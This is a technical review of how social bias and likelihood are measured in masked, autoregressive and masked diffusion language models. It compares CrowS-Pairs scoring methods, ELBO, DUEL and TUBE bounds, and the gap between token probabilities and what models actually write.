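*Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (Zalkikar and Chandra, 2024) scores four masked models on CrowS-Pairs in seven ways. The table shows the preference rates for five of these scores. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa. The attention-weighted score multiplies each token's term by the attention the network gives it. The scores in the last two rows are computed by hiding each token in turn and measuring how far the correct token falls short of the model's best guess.

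| Score | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 60.5 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| All Unmasked Likelihood | 48.3 | 58.8 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| All Unmasked Likelihood, attention-weighted | 48.2 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Shortfall in rank | 61.1 | 58.9 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| Shortfall in log-probability | 60.1 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

BERT is the most biased of the four models by the CrowS-Pairs score and the least biased by All Unmasked Likelihood. Its preference rate drops by 12 points, to below 50%, while RoBERTa's hardly changes. The weights and sentences are the same, so the reversal must come from the scoring method. BERT's drop is more than four times the gap between masked and autoregressive models in WinoQueer.

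Kaneko and Bollegala found smaller shifts in the overall figures for other versions of the models. On CrowS-Pairs, switching from the benchmark's own score to All Unmasked Likelihood lowered BERT from 58.6% to 52.9%, ALBERT from 60.4% to 53.3% and RoBERTa-large from 65.5% to 62.4%, but didn't change their order. The attention-weighted version of All Unmasked Likelihood put BERT above ALBERT. Scores for single categories moved much further. On stereotypes about social class and occupation, BERT went from 58.7% to 41.9%, which reverses its preference from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical.

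Changing the scoring formula doesn't always matter so much. On StereoSet's sentences, RoBERTa-large scores 62.0% with StereoSet's formula in Kaneko and Bollegala's test and 60.8% with the CrowS-Pairs formula in Nangia and colleagues' test. This 1.2-point difference is no larger than the one between the two teams' results for RoBERTa-large when both used the CrowS-Pairs formula on the CrowS-Pairs sentences (65.5% and 64.1%).

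Researchers have tried to establish which score is best by comparing the scores with human judgments. Kaneko and Bollegala tested whether each score could identify the pairs that most annotators considered biased, and their two unmasked scores did best. Zalkikar and Chandra ran a similar test, and one or more of their own scores did best. Both tests measure whether a score can detect a stereotype in a sentence pair, not whether the model would express it. The second test is also limited because only 58 of its 1,508 pairs counted as unbiased.

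Zalkikar and Chandra also ran an experiment in which they knew beforehand which way the scores should move. They trained each model further on either the CrowS-Pairs sentences biased against disadvantaged groups or those biased against advantaged groups, then checked whether each score moved in the expected direction in each of the nine categories. Their log-probability score did so in all 72 cases, the CrowS-Pairs score in 94% and All Unmasked Likelihood in 93%, so the established scores do respond to large changes in a model. But training and testing used the same sentences, and the extra training rewarded correct guesses for hidden tokens, which is almost exactly what the log-probability score measures. The test also compares each model with its own earlier version, so it doesn't show that any of the scores can rank different models.

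These studies each scored one published copy of every model, so they can't show how much a model's preference rate would change if it were retrained with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Until someone measures that variation for the models being compared, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a difference between architectures, even with a perfect scoring method.

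### From OPT to the tests of 2026

Developers of large autoregressive models adopted CrowS-Pairs although it was designed for masked models. Meta reported results for OPT in 2022 and for LLaMA in 2023. The LLaMA report compared the perplexity of the two sentences, which is equivalent to comparing their average log-likelihood per token. The frequency of the group words therefore affects the result, an influence Nangia and colleagues had tried to exclude. A percentage obtained this way measures something different from one obtained with BERT, although both have the same name and the same supposed ideal of 50%.

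The developers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, instead used a prompt to have the model choose between the two sentences. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) used this approach for two autoregressive models and the original CrowS-Pairs score for masked models. The prompt contains both sentences, labelled A and B, and the question of which is more likely.

| Model | Method | Preference rate |
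|---|---|---|
| BERTje | CrowS-Pairs score | 54.8 |
| RobBERT | CrowS-Pairs score | 54.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | CrowS-Pairs score | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt | 59.7 |
| GEITje (Mistral-7B trained further on Dutch) | Prompt | 85.0 |

These figures don't show that GEITje is more biased than BERTje. The prompt template always puts the more stereotyping sentence first, so a habit of answering "A" would raise the score. Such a habit would also produce high rates in every category, and GEITje's ranged from 79% to 89% across all nine. Mistral-7B's rate fell to 22.2% when the prompt asked it to answer as a good, kind person, and rose to 94.5% when the prompt asked it to answer as a bad, mean person. A prompted choice therefore depends heavily on the instructions as well as on the model's associations. Strazda and Spanakis suggest that autoregressive models have a different bias profile from masked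 models, because disability is among the lowest categories for autoregressive models and often among the highest for masked models. The change of method could explain this difference equally well.

Barbosa and colleagues avoided the problem in 2026 by testing only masked models. For autoregressive models, they cite other researchers' use of length-normalised log-likelihoods, prompts, and measures of how much mentioning a group shifts the model's predictions. The older tests remain in use. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and PLL-based scores in their software package. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both datasets to detect bias but warns that they give incomplete evidence, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet "a foundational work".

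### Faults in the sentence pairs

The most influential criticism of these tests concerns their sentences. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of how models interpret pronouns, treating each as a measuring instrument. It found that it is often unclear what the tests are meant to measure, and that they rest on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

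Strazda and Spanakis ran into the same kinds of fault when they translated CrowS-Pairs into Dutch:

- One pair compares "the elderly man" with "the young athletic man", so the second sentence contains an extra description.
- Another pairs "Men are hunters" with "Women are not hunters". The group and the claim both change, and the two sentences express much the same stereotype.
- A third says that poor people are not used to wearing makeup and then says it of white people, so it compares a social class with a race.

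Before releasing CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers validate a sample of the data, and 80% of it passed, against 62% for StereoSet. After the criticism, they added a warning to the dataset's download page that its problems are serious enough that CrowS-Pairs "may not be a good indicator" of social biases in language models.

Other researchers kept or repaired the tests. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, acknowledged the criticism but used both datasets because they were the most common ones for masked models. Using common datasets makes results easier to compare with earlier work but doesn't make them valid. Strazda and Spanakis removed 45 pairs and rewrote many others, following an earlier French version. Govil, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *COBIAS*, also object that whether a statement is biased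 depends heavily on its context, which a single sentence may not provide.

Repairs of this kind matter even more when a study includes both kinds of model, because a faulty pair doesn't affect every score equally. In the pair about the two men, a full log-likelihood includes the log-probability of the extra word "athletic", which lowers the second sentence's score. The CrowS-Pairs score omits that word's probability but still uses the word as context for predicting the rest of the sentence. The same fault could therefore raise an autoregressive model's preference rate and lower a masked model's.

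## Likelihood in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion training differs from BERT's mainly in its masking rate, which varies at random from 0 to 100%, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain. The model can therefore start with a row of blanks, choose a position at random, draw a token from its prediction for that position, and repeat until no blanks remain. If the positions come in the order σ(1), σ(2) and so on, the probability of writing a particular text is the product of the predictions along the way, as in the chain rule. The order is random, so the text's overall probability is the average of these products over all *n*! orders:

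$$P(W) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_{\sigma(j)} \mid w_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, w_{\sigma(j-1)})$$

For any one order, the products for all possible texts of *n* tokens add up to one, so their averages over orders do too. This holds even if the model's predictions are incompatible, in which case different orders give the same text different probabilities. A masked diffusion model therefore has a true log-likelihood, which BERT may lack. This log-likelihood is hard to compute because even a ten-token sentence has 3.6 million orders.

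### The evidence lower bound

Researchers usually compute the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which never exceeds the log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(W) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{masks}}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \text{ hidden}} \log P(w_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]$$

The masking rate *t* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each token is hidden with probability *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over these random choices. At a masking rate of 10%, the sum covers only about a tenth of the text, so multiplying by 1/*t* = 10 scales it up to the full length.

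The weight also gives each kind of context its proper share. In a text of two words, *a* and *b*, the model sometimes predicts *a* with *b* visible and sometimes with both hidden. These cases have probabilities *t*(1 − *t*) and *t*². Dividing by *t* leaves 1 − *t* and *t*, each of which averages one half over all masking rates. (Without the weight, the averages would be one sixth and one third, so the case with both words hidden would count twice as much.) The same goes for *b*, so the bound is

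$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(a) + \log P(b \mid a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(b) + \log P(a \mid b)\big]$$

The brackets contain the text's log-probability when the model writes *a* first and when it writes *b* first. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) prove in *DUEL* that, for a text of any length, the ELBO is the log-probability along one order, averaged over all orders. Golan and colleagues' average over 100 word orders therefore estimates the same quantity, but for models that had hardly any training on sentences that were mostly blank.

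In every order, the last prediction has all the other tokens visible, and these last predictions contribute exactly PLL/*n* to the ELBO. For a 20-token sentence, the other 19 predictions in each order have fewer tokens visible.

### Estimating the bound

To estimate the ELBO, a researcher draws a masking rate, hides tokens at that rate, runs the model once, computes the weighted sum, and averages the results over many draws. The weight 1/*t* makes the results of single draws vary widely. At a masking rate of 1%, most draws from a 20-token sentence hide nothing and contribute zero, while a draw that hides one token multiplies its log-probability by 100. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a steadier version that draws the number of hidden tokens *l* uniformly from 1 to *n* and uses the weight *n*/*l*, which is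 20 when one token of the 20-token sentence is hidden.

Estimating the likelihood bound still takes a lot of computation. Samuel and Charpentier used evenly spaced masking rates to reduce the variation between estimates, but still needed at least 256 runs of the model per text, compared with one for an autoregressive score. They found PLLs faster and more accurate. Evaluations of LLaDA, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, usually use 128 runs. Turok and colleagues tested how the number of runs affects LLaDA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the option with the highest estimated bound is taken as its answer.

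| Runs per answer | PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | LSAT reading comprehension (five options) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 67.9 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 72.9 | 52.0 |
| 128 | 74.8 | 55.4 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 |

With one run, LLaDA does little better than guessing, and its accuracy still rises between 64 and 128 runs. In a stereotype test, the noise from too few runs would pull the preference rate towards 50%, making the model look less biased than it is. Using the same random masks for both sentences of a minimal pair should reduce this noise. Whenever a mask hides the differing word, the model receives identical input for both sentences, and its predictions for the shared words cancel exactly.

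### Why the bound falls short

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the text's average probability over orders, while the ELBO is the average of the logarithms, which is never higher than the log-likelihood. The two are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability, as happens when the model's predictions are compatible. Otherwise the gap grows as the orders disagree more, and it can differ between the two sentences of a pair. In the following invented example, one model scores "She codes" and "He codes".

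| | She codes | He codes |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, with both words hidden | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "codes", given the pronoun | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Probability, pronoun first | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| "codes", with both words hidden | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pronoun, given "codes" | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Probability, "codes" first | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.0100 | 0.0155 |
| Log-likelihood | −4.61 | −4.17 |
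| ELBO | −4.61 | −5.21 |

"She codes" has the higher bound, but a model that fills in the words in random order would write "He codes" about one and a half times as often. The bound is exact for "She codes" because both orders give it the same probability. The two orders give "He codes" probabilities that differ by a factor of 30, so its bound corresponds to a probability of 0.0055, about a third of the true value.

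The disagreement in this example is unusually large for two words. If the two orders' probabilities differed by a factor of two, the shortfall would be only 0.06. But disagreements can add up over a longer text. If the log-probabilities for different orders follow a bell curve, the shortfall is half their variance. Golan and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 3 units in RoBERTa on eight-word sentences, which would give a shortfall of 4.5 units, or a factor of 90 in probability. A diffusion model should have a smaller shortfall because its training includes sentences in which most words are blank.

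For very short sentences, a researcher can avoid the bound. The 720 orders of a six-token sentence share most of their contexts. At least one of the six tokens can be hidden in only 63 ways, so 63 runs of the model produce every prediction needed for the exact average. Ten tokens take 1,023 runs, but 20 take more than a million.

All these scores assume a fixed number of tokens. If the tokenizer splits "codes" but not the word that replaces it, the two sentences have different lengths, and their scores come from separate distributions, one for each length. The same problem arises in BERT when "souvenir" and "key" are swapped.

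### DUEL and fixed unmasking rules

In practice, developers use a deterministic rule to choose which blanks to fill next, because filling them in random order produces worse text. Such a rule always chooses the same positions for the same partly revealed text. The most common rule is greedy confidence, which at each step fills the blank whose most probable token has the highest probability. The rule determines only the position, and the model still draws the token at random.

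Turok and colleagues showed that such a rule makes the likelihood easy to compute. For a given text, only one order is consistent with the rule, so every other order has a probability of zero and drops out of the sum. Their method, DUEL, finds that order by replaying the generation of the text:

1. Start with every token hidden and run the model.
2. Use the rule to choose the next position.
3. Record the log-probability of the text's actual token at that position, and fill the token in.
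4. Run the model again and continue until nothing is hidden.

The sum of the recorded log-probabilities is the exact log-likelihood of the text under that rule. In the example, suppose that with both words hidden, the model's most likely pronoun is "he" at 0.2 and its most likely verb is "works" at 0.3. Greedy confidence then fills in the verb first, so "She codes" gets a probability of 0.010 and "He codes" gets 0.001. A left-to-right rule gives them 0.010 and 0.030, which reverses the preference. The same model would therefore generate these sentences at different rates under the two rules.

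DUEL also works for rules that fill in several blanks at once, but the model then draws those tokens independently, which changes the distribution. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) illustrates this with a toy collection of 100 sequences. The first two tokens are A B in 34 of them, A′ B in 35, A B′ in 21 and A′ B′ in 10. Filling in one token at a time reproduces these proportions, so A′ B is the most probable pair. If the model fills in both at once, it uses only the separate frequencies of A (55%) and B (69%), and A B becomes the most probable pair at 38%, while A′ B falls to 31%.

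### The measured gap to autoregressive models

Turok and colleagues rescored existing models without retraining them. The table gives perplexities on web text for models with 110 million parameters. Lower is better, and a matching autoregressive model has a perplexity of 17.54. BD3-LM generates blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion within each block.

| Model | ELBO | DUEL, greedy confidence | Share of the gap removed |
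|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD | 24.10 | 22.58 | 23% |
| MDLM | 22.98 | 21.86 | 21% |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 4 | 20.73 | 19.73 | 31% |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 16 | 22.27 | 20.76 | 32% |

They also reran an earlier scaling study, which had concluded that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss (average negative log-likelihood per token). With DUEL and a left-to-right rule, the factor fell to about 9. This sounds like a bigger change than it is. At the largest budget, the autoregressive loss was 2.436, and the diffusion loss fell from 2.897 to 2.825, which removes only 16% of the difference. Loss improves so slowly with compute that a small change in loss is worth a great deal of compute. (Better training can narrow the gap too, and Kuleshov and colleagues cite *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive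 Language Models* (2026) for recent gains in efficiency.)

The results for multiple-choice questions matter more for likelihood probes, because they depend on how a model ranks texts. On six tests with fairly long answers, LLaDA averaged 54.3% with the ELBO, 56.8% with DUEL under greedy confidence and 58.5% with DUEL from left to right. On LSAT reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.1%, so the scoring method must have changed the model's choice on at least 9.7% of the questions. Turok and colleagues left out tests with short answers, where they expect the scores to be nearly the same.

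When DUEL reveals one token at a time, it needs one run per token. For these answers it needed 18 to 29 runs, compared with 128 for the ELBO. For a text of 1,024 tokens, however, DUEL with MDLM took 1,328 times as long as a single-run estimate of the ELBO.

A DUEL score replaces the random order with a rule, so it isn't simply a tighter version of the bound. It can be lower than the ELBO, as it was for MDLM on one of seven other text collections. The improvements therefore don't show how far the ELBO falls below the likelihood it is meant to approximate.

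### TUBE's upper bound

Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, keep the random order and bound the log-likelihood from above. They use the fact that the logarithm's curve lies below all of its tangents. For any positive guess ψ at the text's probability,

$$\log P(W) \le \log \psi + \frac{P(W) - \psi}{\psi}$$

and the two sides are equal when the guess is right. For "He codes", a guess of 0.010 gives an upper bound of −4.06, against a true value of −4.17. The best guess in their tests was the model's own average probability over a separate sample of orders.

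The right side contains *P*(*W*) itself instead of its logarithm, so a researcher can replace it with an average over a few random orders without biasing the result. Other upper bounds apply a logarithm or a similar function after sampling, which can put the estimate below the true value. This happened with two of the three other bounds that Ivanov and colleagues tested.

TUBE was applied to BD3-LM on web text. An upper bound on likelihood gives a lower bound on perplexity, so the true perplexity lies between the values in the second and third columns. The bound in the third column is computed by taking the logarithm after averaging over many orders, which makes it tighter than the ordinary ELBO.

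| Block size | TUBE | Many-order bound | Ordinary ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.74 | 18.46 (exact) | 21.36 |
| 8 | 18.67 | 19.24 | 22.18 |
| 16 | 18.47 | 19.30 | 22.81 |

Even the most favourable values are above the autoregressive model's 17.54, so the autoregressive model does assign this text a higher likelihood. For blocks of four, Ivanov and colleagues computed the exact value from all 24 orders. The ELBO's shortfall from that value accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gap. The exact value is also better than the 19.73 that Turok and colleagues got for blocks of four with greedy confidence, although the two groups' ELBO figures also differ slightly. A rule that produces better text doesn't necessarily give human text a higher likelihood.

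Two-sided bounds show which of two sentences a model gives the higher probability when the lower bound for one is above the upper bound for the other. In the example, they don't settle the comparison, because the log-likelihood of "She codes" is −4.61, which lies between the bounds of −5.21 and −4.06 for "He codes". For blocks of eight, the TUBE and many-order bounds differ by an average of 0.03 per token, or 0.6 for a 20-token sentence. This suggests that, in real models, they could separate sentences whose probabilities differ by clearly more than a factor of two. With the ordinary ELBO as the lower bound, the factor would have to exceed 30. Sampling error widens both margins, and Ivanov and colleagues warn that good guesses for ψ are hard to find for long texts not divided into blocks.

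### DiffScore

*DIFFSCORE* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaDA to judge the quality of translations, summaries and descriptions of data. Its default score averages the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of dividing their sum by the masking rate *t*, which avoids extreme values when *t* is small. The paper contrasts this score with the strict ELBO, but the steadier formula from Ou and colleagues implies that the two are closely related. If masking rates are drawn uniformly, the score's expected value is the ELBO divided by the text's length, apart from draws that hide no tokens.

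The table gives average agreement with human ratings, mostly as correlations. GPTScore uses log-likelihoods from GPT-2 Large, and BARTScore uses log-likelihoods from a fine-tuned BART model.

| Task | GPTScore | DiffScore | BARTScore | DiffScore, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.342 | 0.356 |
| Summaries | 0.477 | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.544 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.310 |

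Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage to scoring with context on both sides, but LLaDA also has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, which is itself larger than BART. Dream, another masked diffusion model, did little better than chance without fine-tuning and only about as well as BARTScore after fine-tuning. The results show that a diffusion score can be useful for judging text, but they don't show that it is better than an autoregressive score from an equally good model.

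Their analysis by masking rate is more informative about PLLs. On a set of rated summaries, scores from masking rates of up to 50% agreed best with ratings of fluency, while scores from a rate of 90% agreed best with ratings of coherence and relevance. Computing a PLL masks only one token at a time, so this result supports Salazar and colleagues' view that PLLs measure fluency, and suggests that they capture little of a longer text's coherence.

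### The counterpart of an autoregressive log-likelihood

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to compare with an autoregressive log-likelihood. For the invented pair, the choice decides the result.

| Score | She codes | He codes | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −4.61 | −5.21 | She |
| Exact, random order | −4.61 | −4.17 | He |
| Exact, left to right | −4.61 | −3.51 | He |
| Exact, greedy confidence | −4.61 | −6.91 | She |
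| PLL | −3.91 | −5.81 | She |

If the model's predictions were compatible, the first four scores would be identical for each sentence, and only the PLL would differ. Disagreement among the first four therefore comes from imperfect learning. The PLL measures something else even in a perfect model, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a log-likelihood, although it takes little compute and is often accurate on tests of grammar.

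Ou and colleagues defend the ELBO as a tight and effective substitute for the likelihood of a whole text. They used it in reinforcement learning, where training must estimate how much an update has changed the probability of a text. On Sudoku puzzles, training was stable when it used the whole bound but collapsed when it treated each token's share of the bound as a separate probability. They point out that a single token's share can't be interpreted that way. A researcher therefore shouldn't treat the summed shares of only some words as the probability of those words.

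Their success doesn't show that the bound is tight enough for a likelihood probe. Reinforcement learning compares the same text under two versions of a model, so much of the bound's shortfall may cancel. A probe compares two texts under one model, and their shortfalls can differ. The exact results for blocks of four also show a sizeable shortfall, about 0.15 per token.

Turok and colleagues favour the exact likelihood under the rule that the model uses in practice. This is the closest in meaning to an autoregressive log-likelihood, which is also the log-probability that a model writes a text by its usual procedure. Changing the rule can't affect the ELBO, but it did change DUEL scores, which agreed with an AI judge in all 14 comparisons between rules in which the judge had a clear preference. DUEL under the deployed rule is the best choice for measuring what a deployed model is likely to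 write, though neither it nor the usual autoregressive score accounts for settings that exclude improbable tokens.

A left-to-right rule suits comparisons of what two models have learned, because both models then predict each token from the same context. It was also the more accurate rule on LLaDA's multiple-choice tests. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* argues that left to right is probably the most reliable order for generation.

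Current practice often mixes log-likelihoods with variational bounds. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) tests Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, an NVIDIA model, on multiple-choice questions, ranking the answers by log-likelihood in the model's autoregressive mode and by the variational bound in its diffusion mode. A difference in results between the modes could then come from the bound as well as from the predictions.

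Masked diffusion models have one advantage over autoregressive models in stereotype tests. They can start with any words in place and fill in the rest, so a researcher can leave the group words visible and compute the likelihood of the shared words, either exactly or as a bound. The CrowS-Pairs score approximates this likelihood, which researchers can rarely compute with an autoregressive model.

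### Which current models these methods cover

Kuleshov and colleagues report that LLaDA, now at up to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models, at 3 to 35 billion, both use masking. By default, both first fill in the positions predicted with the most confidence, so DUEL applies. Turok and colleagues report that Dream and SDAR also use deterministic rules. DUEL doesn't cover procedures that choose positions at random or that hide tokens again to correct them. LLaDA and the Nemotron models can both correct tokens this way.

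Most of these methods do not apply to Google's DiffusionGemma, a uniform-state model that starts from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any token at every step. Uniform-state models have their own ELBO, but because they don't use masks, they have no unmasking order for DUEL to replay and no masked predictions to sum into a PLL.

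## From a sentence score to a disposition

Even an exact log-likelihood describes only one text. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as how often a model insults people or gives dangerous advice.

### What a disposition is

To define a model's disposition exactly, let *c* be the input, *g* the procedure for generating text (including its temperature) and *B* the set of all outputs of the kind in question. The disposition is then the probability that the model's output belongs to *B*:

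$$D = \sum_{x \in B} P_g(x \mid c)$$

If the conditions cover many inputs, *D* is the average over them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the value for a single input its elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

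A high score for a hostile sentence may instead reflect knowledge of what people write, the fluency of the sentence, or approval of what it states. Suppose a model gives a common slur a 5% probability of filling the blank in this news report: 'The court heard that he had shouted "___" at the driver.' The table gives other invented measurements of the same model.

| Measurement | Probability | What it mainly reflects |
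|---|---|---|
| The slur inside the quotation | 0.05 | Knowledge of what people write |
| The second half of the slur, given the first half and the rest of the sentence | 0.99 | Fluency |
| "Yes", when a user asks whether it is acceptable to call a driver this | 0.001 | Approval |
| Any slur in a reply to a driver who asks for help | 0.000001 | Disposition to insult users |

The 5% reflects accurate knowledge of court reports of this kind, which often quote slurs. It also reflects a narrow disposition, because an autoregressive model given this report up to the quotation would write the slur about 5% of the time. That matters to a newspaper that drafts reports with the model, but it is very weak evidence about how the model treats drivers. Approval is separate from both knowledge and disposition, since a model could condemn the slur whenever a user asks about it and still use it in fiction,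 or endorse a prejudiced claim when asked and never otherwise raise the subject.

A single score can't separate these possibilities, but comparing scores under different conditions can. A researcher can remove the quotation marks, ask the model for its opinion, or place the slur in the model's own reply. If the probability is high only inside the quotation, it probably reflects the model's knowledge of what people write.

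### From scores to behaviour

For an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the chance of sampling exactly that text at temperature 1. Any single text in *B* therefore sets a lower limit on the disposition:

$$D \ge P(x \mid c) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } B$$

If one threatening reply has a probability of 1%, the model threatens people at least 1% of the time under those conditions. A low probability for that reply doesn't show that threats are rare, because there may be millions of other threatening replies. A preference for a stereotyping sentence over its counterpart doesn't set a useful minimum for how often the model stereotypes. The model could give the first sentence twice the probability of the second and still almost never write either, if both probabilities are near 10⁻¹⁵.

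Sampling settings change how often a model produces a token with a given probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, the first appears 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and every time at temperature 0.

A masked model has no standard way of generating text, so *g* in the definition is unspecified. A researcher could choose repeated resampling, but Sana and colleagues warn that it may produce different biases from those seen when the model fills a single blank. For a masked diffusion model, the unmasking rule is part of *g*, so the same weights can have different dispositions under different rules.

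Since companies mostly use BERT-like models as classifiers, the relevant disposition is usually how the model classifies text after further training. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether WinoQueer scores predict this. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They checked, for example, whether a model was more likely to classify "They are overly sensitive" as following from "They are transgender" than from "They are cis", although it follows from neither.

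The WinoQueer scores were poor predictors of bias in the trained classifiers. Across 18 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, they explained at most 33% of the variation in any of eight measures of that bias. Further training on tweets by LGBTQ+ people lowered RoBERTa-base's WinoQueer preference rate from 69.2% to 54.3%, but the model's main classification score rose from 73.5% to 77.7%.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the classification measures, which also agreed poorly with one another. Only five of their 28 pairings had a squared correlation above 0.5. Each model also had only one training run. The main measure counts an item as biased if the LGBTQ+ premise makes the conclusion even slightly more probable, so a classifier that correctly answered "neutral" every time could still get a high bias score.

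### Probabilities and written text

Autoregressive models allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare the probabilities with what the model writes. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) did this for misgendering with six models. One item reads "Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Reise was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The probability test fills the blank with each of four pronouns and picks the most probable version. The writing test stops before the blank, lets the model continue, and records the first pronoun it writes.

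Across three datasets, the two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items. On the dataset with Reise, their correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns. On another dataset, where the test sentences came from the models' own writing, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models would be unlikely to write the fixed templates, which makes those templates a poor guide to behaviour.

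However, the near-zero correlations exaggerate the problem. If a model passes almost every item in one test, its results have little variation to correlate with those of the other test, and Mixtral-8x22B passed the probability test on every "xe" item. The tests would also disagree sometimes even if the probabilities were perfectly informative. If "they" is correct and has 70% of the probability, the model passes the probability test every time, but its sampled answer is wrong 30% of the time. Reporting the 70% itself would avoid this.

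Generated text is also hard to score. Two of the researchers read 2,400 outputs and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name. The automatic count missed misgendering later in the text and couldn't distinguish pronouns that referred to somebody else.

### First tokens and chat training

Many opinion surveys of language models use an even simpler probe. The prompt lists the answers as A, B and C, and the researcher takes the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with seven others, using ten chat and reasoning models to generate 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. The table shows how well each model's answers agreed when the options were reordered or relabelled, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

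| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model writes an answer, restricted to the listed options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model writes freely, then classifies its own answer | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In the larger models, written answers were far more stable. They also usually matched the answers of real survey respondents better. This makes them better for simulating voters, which was the aim of the study, but it doesn't show which method best predicts what a model would tell a user.

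In an earlier study, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities directly with the written answers. The most probable letter differed from the written answer on 66.2% of opinion questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and on 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions. The probe was also easy to sway. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than the probabilities when the prompt changed, except in a model whose first token already matched its written answer.

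These failures are consistent with the link between log-likelihood and sampling. A chat model may open with "Sure" 97% of the time and with any of the letters less than 1% of the time. Comparing the letters' probabilities then measures what the model would do in a situation that almost never occurs. The probability of a complete answer, including "Sure", would still be the chance of sampling it.

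Chat training makes this problem worse because it concentrates probability on a few openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on maths problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.995 to the most probable opening token and 0.0000003 to the 20th. Forcing the model to begin with a less probable token hardly changed how often it reached the right answer. In the version without chat training, probabilities were more evenly spread, and accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opening to 55.3% with the 20th. So in the chat model, an opening's very low probability mostly reflected how the model usually phrases its answers rather than a worse answer.

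A probe of a chat model should therefore score complete replies in the chat format. Scoring a sentence on its own, as CrowS-Pairs does, measures how the model would continue a document, and few users ask a chat model to do that.

### Probabilities and prompted judgements

Another approach is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. White and Arase did this with FreqBLiMP, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" for each sentence. A small Gemma 4 model chose the right sentence in 78.3% of pairs with common words when they compared sentence probabilities, but in only 56.4% when they asked it. With the rarest words, accuracy was 76.4% when they compared sentence probabilities and 49.4%, no better than guessing, when they asked.

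Larger models judge grammaticality much better when asked directly, but their answers still don't closely match the probabilities they assign. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on grammatical minimal pairs. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when scored by sentence probability, while smaller models showed the reverse. Agreement between the two methods, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25.

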